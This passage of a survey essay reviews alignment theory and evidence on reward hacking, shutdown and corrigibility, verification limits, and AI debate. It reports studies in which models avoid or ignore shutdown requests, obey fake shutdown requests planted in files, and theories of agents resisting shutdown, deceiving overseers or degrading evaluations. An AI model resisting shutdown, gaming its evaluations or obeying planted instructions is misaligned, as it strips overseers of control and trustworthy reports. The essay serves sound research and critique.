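Here *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain. In a simple case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in a million is safe, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe one. *D* is then ½ log₂(0.5/0.000001) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.999999), or about 9 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 9 billion bits. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to pick out about a billion safe ones for at least one to be available.

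Nine billion bits is about a gigabyte, which is not obviously too much for a designer to supply. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If so, no designer could write or teach a safe objective, and the only way to avoid catastrophe with a fixed consequentialist objective would be to limit the agent's capability. They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than an ignorant policy. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that amount.

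The weakest assumption is that the value of each outcome is independent of every other's. Under this assumption, an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, and argue that a group may be as hard to attain as any one of its members. This difficulty seems doubtful for broad groups. A grid can run normally in countless ways, and a capable agent can usually find one. If *p* were ½ for such a group, the bound in the example would fall from 9 billion bits to 18 bits. So the dispute is largely about whether outcomes that matter to us fall into broad groups of similar value, or whether small differences between them can be disastrous.

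*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revised its reference points in November. The upper one is now the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, orthogonal value, is the value of a simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences. If these are 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.99, while an agent that scores 40 has undone 60% of what makes the present better than an arbitrary arrangement of the world. This scale is more useful than a comparison with the best possible result, since an agent can fall far short of that and still do good. It also avoids comparing a careless agent with a malicious one.

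### Feedback, learning and understanding

All these theorems are weaker if people can correct the objective as they go. In the village, someone who checked the water supply regularly could tell the robot to favour the crop until the split was even and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works in which, at each check, the person gives the robot an objective based on the attributes that matter most at that moment relative to the resources those attributes use. Value then rises at every step if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. The person must also be able to change the objective, which a robot with reason to keep its present goal might resist.

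Marklund and colleagues likewise limit their theorem to objectives fixed in advance, and regard continual feedback as a promising remedy. The value of feedback depends on whether people can still judge what they see. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that exploits gaps in a fixed evaluation from one that makes the evaluation less reliable, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. The paper conjectures that in the second case a more capable agent might degrade the checks faster than people could improve them.

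Learning the objective from people does not remove the problem either. The bound on information holds whether a designer writes the objective in code or a neural network infers it from human choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern as with the water table. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later the model reaches unfamiliar responses whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons between responses. The objective implied by this method can also misrepresent what people prefer, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which cites recent work on the method.

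A more serious challenge is that today's models, unlike the boat in the racing game, can often tell what a designer meant. They have read much of the internet, which contains far more than a gigabyte of evidence about human preferences. The world is further evidence, because people have spent centuries arranging it to suit themselves. The November paper makes this point, which is hard to reconcile with the March theorem, where the range of attainable outcomes provides no information about what the designer wants. A shortage of information therefore seems a weaker reason for concern than the theorem suggests.

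A system can know what people want and still have been trained to maximise something else. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from researchers whose systems surprised them, many by satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose. They conclude that large models trained on internet data have not solved this problem and can make it worse, since a more capable model can find more loopholes. Anecdotes can't show how often this happens, and these don't show that a deployed model is maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their theorem applies when developers train a model with a reward, stop training early and deploy it without further learning.

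## Would an agent let people switch it off?

People can correct a flawed objective only if the agent lets them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. It also doesn't deceive those people, repairs safety measures that break, and builds only agents that are corrigible too.

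If instrumental convergence holds, an agent will usually have a reason to be incorrigible. A designer could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the off switch, but the agent would then have a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

They studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another for shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent behaves as follows:

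- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent a press.
- It doesn't try to cause one.
- It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise it does its normal work.

### Utility indifference

Suppose a robot expects its work to be worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. It can give up 1 unit of work to either lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows its expected utility for three ways of rewarding shutdown.

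| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| Whatever the robot would expect from working | **10** | 9 | 9 |

If the reward for shutdown is too low, the robot interferes to prevent shutdown, and if it is too high, the robot tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm someone. A fixed reward of 10 would work here, but it would become too low as soon as the robot's prospects improved.

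Utility indifference, a method due to Armstrong, recalculates the reward for each action *a*. It adds this correction to the utility of shutting down:

*f*(*a*) = (expected utility of working if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected utility of shutting down if someone presses, given *a*).

After the correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down after a press and that it won't give up even a little utility just to change the chance of a press.

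The robot also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for cranes, and software that ignores the button is slightly cheaper. If the cranes keep moving after someone presses the button, the shutdown goes much worse, but the correction compensates the robot for that loss, so it writes the cheaper software. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

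The agent can also "manage the news". Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility of working, given no press, rises to 10. The correction now gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might get people to press it by doing something destructive after every bad outcome.

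Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might solve the news management problem. They were less hopeful about the crane problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot aims to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. If the person decides to switch it off, that decision is evidence that its plan was bad, whereas a shutdown caused by lightning would not be.

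Suppose a robot is considering an action worth either +10 or −10 to a person. The person knows which, but the robot knows only that the action has an 80% chance of being good. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the person always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, letting the person decide has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

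| Chance that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | How often a real judge must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | more than 50% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | more than 80% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | more than 99% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

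The last column allows for mistakes by the person. If the person is right with probability *r*, deferring in the 80% case is worth 0.8 × *r* × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *r*) × 10 = 10*r* − 2. This is more than 6 only if *r* is above 0.8. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone who is right more often than its own best guess.

A robot has more reason to defer when the possible harm is larger. If an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of −500, the robot should defer to anyone who is right more than about two-thirds of the time. The model in *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

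An agent is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. For example, a self-driving car should not let a toddler travelling alone to preschool switch it off. But the car's designers must then trust it to judge correctly whether a passenger is a toddler.

### When the robot stops deferring

A robot with the wrong prior can be confident and mistaken. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and being switched off 0. The robot thinks its action has a 99% chance of being good when the real chance is 50%, and the person judges correctly 90% of the time. The robot acts without asking, which is worth 0 on average, although deferring to the person would have been worth 4.

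Soares and colleagues describe a worse case, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and to find out what satisfies them. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would learn from people's reactions. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it was always certain that satisfaction was the right goal.

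Even a robot with a good prior may stop deferring as it learns. Each piece of evidence about what people want can make it more confident, and once its confidence exceeds the person's reliability, it does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The loss of deference matters less if the robot has correctly learned what we want, though even then it may lack a fact that the person knows. It remains a problem if the robot has learned the wrong thing.

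Making the robot as unsure as possible isn't a solution either, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), some uncertainty is necessary if people make mistakes, but it isn't always enough.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

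| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1 and +2 on version 2, so the user allows it only on version 2, and the pair averages 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking, which averages +1, and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75.

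If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could make every decision well, and the average would be 2. But a powerful AI may know far more than it can explain. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant send a limited message, or giving the user more information, can make the assistant defer less often.

### Thornley's three theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what is best for people. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents with other goals and proves three theorems that apply to a wide range of them.

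1. **An agent with a preference about the button acts on it.** If it would rather keep running, it tries to prevent a press, and if it would rather shut down, it tries to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows.
2. **Useful agents usually have such a preference.** Suppose an agent discovers facts, and can have a short or a long life with anywhere from 0 to 5 discoveries. It prefers more discoveries to fewer in a life of a given length. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons between a short life and a long one.
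3. **Patient agents will pay to act on it.** An agent that prefers 101 discoveries tomorrow to 50 today will, under the theorem's conditions, give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would cost it tomorrow's 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that nobody in the first theorem has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to whether it obeyed.

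Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but argues that we couldn't be confident the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still mislead the person about to press it, or build a copy of itself that has no button. Thorstad answers that an agent that doesn't do everything we want can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

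Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't show how likely a trained agent is to resist, but Thornley mainly uses them to list the conditions a designer could try to break.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley chose to break the completeness condition. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two lives of different lengths, however good or bad either is. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two lives chooses between them at random.

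Thornley argues that an agent in the real world can't be certain how long it will run, so it chooses between sets of probabilities over the same possible lengths. This is a reply to the objection that a POST agent might resist shutdown half the time. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown.

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
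|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of life, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length. Resisting only raises its chance of a longer life, which has no value to this agent. Under some further assumptions about competent agents, Thornley proves that a POST agent never resists when resisting would leave it with fewer paperclips at each length of life. The proof doesn't cover cases where resisting loses no paperclips.

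Thorstad compares this agent to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will wish he had kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipated the comparison and argues that such reasoning fails for people because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, but a POST agent has no corresponding preference between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with two.

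This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but not Thorstad's complaint about performance. Suppose an agent can choose between stopping now with one coin and continuing for an hour to collect a thousand. A POST agent continues only half the time, and would do the same for a million coins. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful, since they pursue their goals effectively in whatever time they have. Performance could still suffer greatly in jobs where the agent should decide how long to work, so whether POST is worth that loss depends partly on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

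### Training agents to be neutral

To train a POST agent, developers have it repeat the same task many times and reward it less for choosing a run length it has already chosen. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose at random. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. With typical settings, choosing it a fifth time multiplies the reward by 0.81, while switching to the short one multiplies it by 1.23. The reward also depends on how the agent's result compares with the best possible for that length, so longer runs have no built-in advantage.

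*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and to grids the agents hadn't seen. Those agents chose fairly randomly between lengths, and collected 11–18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents with ordinary training did.

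A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one question, a model is writing a speech and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time raising the chance of a late shutdown to 70%, but both scores then fall by one point. This trade raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it. Training cut the average probability of accepting such trades from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

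This is encouraging because the models had trained only on questions that didn't involve chance. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and answering multiple-choice questions about a hypothetical shutdown is very different from being able to prevent a real one.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) breaks up the utility function instead. It has five separate terms, in order of priority:

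1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large side effects
5. doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower term can make up for a loss on a higher one, which is possible only if there is a limit on how much the lower terms can be worth. In the file-deletion example, if the user would allow code only on version 2, an assistant with old code gains 1.5 on average by not asking. A penalty of 2 for not asking is therefore enough to make it ask, but no fixed penalty would be enough if the task could be worth any amount.

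Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game. In the file-deletion example, this lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. A second theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If such an agent learns each term with only a small average error and plans almost optimally, the chance that it violates any of the safety requirements is below a calculable bound.

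There is no guarantee that an agent will stay corrigible if an attacker can rewrite it. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a program ever stops. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi describes an efficient randomised check for this case.

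The main difficulty is that someone still has to define or teach "deferring" and "access". Soares and colleagues had warned against making an agent preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. In a strict ranking, even a tiny gain on a higher-ranked term outweighs the whole task. Nayebi's theorem partly addresses this by allowing for errors in what the agent learns. But the average error can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large, and an attempt to shut down a powerful agent might be such a situation.

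*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from all three approaches. Under non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, as in Nayebi's ranking.

### How current models respond

Researchers can now measure whether models stop when someone tells them to. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Explicitly telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad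 concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance.

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, and let seven newer models check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two standard sets of tasks, and in 1.4% of cases based on real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the standard sets.

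Most models resisted more often when they had no way to check requests. On the same set of tasks, Qwen's resistance rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. Some resistance of this kind is sensible, because an agent that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files that the models read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one. The off-switch game leaves out the problem of fake requests, because its robot always knows who is pressing the switch.

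Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, often because they had work to finish. One treated a warning that its budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry. On the standard tasks, most models that failed to comply kept working without openly refusing. This looks more like too much focus on finishing the task than a plan to survive, though the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones. The tests also measure only whether a model stops when told to, not whether it would disable a switch to keep people from stopping it.

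## Can anyone prove that a program smarter than its checkers is safe?

A test shows how a model behaved in the cases somebody tried, while a proof could cover every case, including the first time a powerful system has a real chance to disable its off switch. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can predict what every program will do, and some writers have concluded from this that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe.

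### Halting and Rice's theorem

Turing's result concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the code of any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether the program would stop on that input. We can then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and follows three steps:

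1. It runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own code.
2. If the answer is "it stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops.

Now we give Contrary its own code. If the checker's answer is "it stops", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

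In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, such as eventually printing a 7. For any program and input, we can write a second program that silently runs the first one on that input and prints a 7 if and only if it stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints a 7 would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour. Properties of the code itself fall outside the theorem and can be easy to check, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

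### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to AI. Their ideal containment strategy blocks a program if running it would harm people and allows it otherwise, so it has to decide which programs are harmful. For any program *T* and input *I*, they construct a second program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. This second program causes harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist.

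To connect this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, objects that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could design a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

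CSER's reply seems right. Also, a machine that can simulate any program can't necessarily act on the result. A laptop with no connection to a bank vault can run any program, but we don't need to predict what those programs will do to know that it won't open the vault. A guard might also be able to stop a harmful action as it begins, without having predicted it.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero. In their preprint (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), they pointed out that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, but they doubted that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. CSER agrees that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice.

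### Rules that evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper can establish about programs that an AI assistant submits. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rules judge only what an observer can see a program do.
- The gatekeeper needs finite evidence for every verdict, and a machine must be able to check that evidence.

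In the table, "opening the safe" stands for any forbidden action.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

We can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it until it does. But no finite record of a run can show that the safe will stay closed forever. It can also be impossible to confirm that a program leaks a secret. If we run it with two different secrets and one run has produced a longer report so far, the other may just be slower and later produce the same report.

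One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

Another example is a program written for a particular rulebook. It searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, because it would then open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but has no certificate. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier it was written for.

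Programs like these are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% of those whose behaviour the study could determine were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. A superintelligence might deliberately write the rare kind, but a gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't certify.

### Certificates for systems that change

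In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a certificate would survive a system rewriting itself. For a fixed system, the paper relies mainly on known theorems. We can in principle check one finite machine exhaustively, though this may take far too long. We can't do the same for finite machines of every size at once, because any program that halts does so on some finite machine, and a general method would therefore solve the halting problem.

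For changing systems, the paper models self-modification as an algorithm that turns any program into a successor. Its main theorem assumes that:

- the successor's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour;
- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, since some programs have it and others lack it.

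Gumbau Mezquita then concludes, more strongly, that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. This does not follow, as an example in the paper shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the upgrade makes it answer only when the input is 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe when upgraded, so if we know the present version is safe, we also know the next one won't be. In general, though, no algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe.

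Some upgrade rules do make the next version unpredictable. For example, the successor might be safe only if a puzzle set by the old version has no solution. But the paper goes too far in concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. If each version of a program prints its version number and stops, every version behaves differently and all of them are harmless.

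Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a checker only runs a program on a finite list of tests, some program will pass them all and misbehave elsewhere, even if the list grows with each version. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a checker that reads the code can establish more.

### What the theorems leave possible

A short proof can cover infinitely many steps, which no test could do. For example, a program could start a counter at 0, keep adding 2 forever, and open the safe if the counter is ever odd. Its code contains the forbidden action. But 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so the program never opens the safe.

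A gatekeeper can also restrict the class of programs it accepts. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is the class of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A glance at the code shows that a program belongs to this class and is therefore safe. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have verified restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling, but argue that such restrictions would rule out the hardest problems people want a superintelligence to solve. CSER points to bigger successes, such as an operating system whose implementation has been proved correct. The theorems don't establish how much a verifiable system could do, and researchers in proof-based safety programmes are trying to find out.

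A checker can avoid accepting any unsafe program if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for extending the core of an operating system, admits only extensions that it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. A superintelligence could then find the proof, which is the hard part, and a much simpler machine could check it.

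A time limit makes every question decidable, because we can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the time limit is a million steps, the checker must take roughly a million steps on some programs. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, so checking everything it might do can take about 2^*m* steps.

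### Checking a stronger machine

That limit applies to a checker working alone. A weak checker can sometimes verify an answer much faster if a stronger machine does most of the computation and answers questions about it. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof between a verifier (the checker) and a prover (the stronger machine).

A colour-blind person can use the same idea to check a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. She holds the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. A friend who can't see any difference will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give her very good evidence of a difference she can't see.

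The verifier can check a computation by asking the prover about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover substitutes a false polynomial for the true one, and the verifier compares the two at a point picked at random from a million, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 100,000. Adi Shamir (1992) used polynomials to prove that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, however long it takes.

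This method needs a precise mathematical description of the task. It fails in general when the task depends partly on what a person would say, because the verifier can only ask the person and has no formula for the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) finds two exceptions. A single prover is enough if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the person's answers were wrong, or if those answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

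### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems, Alice and Bob, compete with a person as the judge. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until the range is a single number.

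| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the numbers up to a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

Idealised debate can solve every problem in PSPACE in a similar way. A computation with limited memory may still take 2^100 steps. Alice states the result and what is in the memory halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the amount of the debate the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

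Shamir's single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, so in this idealised setting the second debater adds nothing. Debate has the advantage when a person has to answer the last question, such as whether a study has a serious flaw.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because Alice and Bob need unlimited computing power to play perfectly. Whether debate works in practice depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can test that claim. In their small experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

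### Making honesty affordable

An honest debater who needs far more computing power than the liar may lose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

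In one example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks raters about that study. Alice wins if the proportion who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Errors too small to notice can add up over a long argument. For human judgements that involve chance, the theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*ε, for some number *K*. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. The published protocol requires about 20 million judgements when *K* is 1.

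This version works only if a person could in principle check the whole argument, which may be impossibly long. Recursive debate splits a claim into smaller claims so that nobody has to write the whole argument out, but then a liar can hide the error. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 smaller ones, each as hard to check as a cipher is to break. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob knows the argument is wrong but can't show where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

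Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead ask Bob only to estimate the probability of each smaller claim, and here he can say 99% for all of them. To win, Alice must pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. She knows no more than Bob about where the error is, so on average she gains nothing by picking any of them. The paper proves that an honest Bob can do this with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

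However, the judge will also reject some good arguments. If all 100 smaller claims were true but nobody could verify them, Bob could still give each a 99% probability, and the argument would look just like the false one. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. For example, she could offer 100 pieces of evidence of which any 80 are enough. Unstable arguments make the method less useful, but they don't let a dishonest Alice win. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

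All these protocols rely on assumptions about the people and the training:

- **Human judges** must answer the final small question correctly. If most raters share a mistake, the debate will reproduce it. The 2023 paper leaves judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem.
- **The debaters** must be able to predict human judgements accurately.
- **Training** must find the honest strategy. The theorems show that a good honest strategy exists, not that a neural network will learn it.

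*How to Avoid Debate* adds that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

Gumbau Mezquita's objection to AI supervision in general is that a weak supervisor will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them will need a supervisor of its own. This is a problem if the supervisor must certify everything a system will ever do. A debate checks one answer at a time, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, but debate gives no guarantee about actions that nobody debates.

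### Trusting a successor

The program that searches for its own certificate also shows why a reasoning system has trouble proving its own reliability. We know that program is safe because we assume that the rulebook makes no mistakes. Suppose the rulebook accepts proofs in some logic, and the logic could prove that the rulebook makes no mistakes. Our reasoning would then give a proof in that logic that the program is safe. The program would find the proof and open the safe, so the rulebook would have made a mistake. A logic strong enough to express this argument therefore can't prove its own reliability unless it is unreliable. Löb's theorem, which led the program in *Embedded Agency* to take $5 instead of $10, is a more general version of this result.

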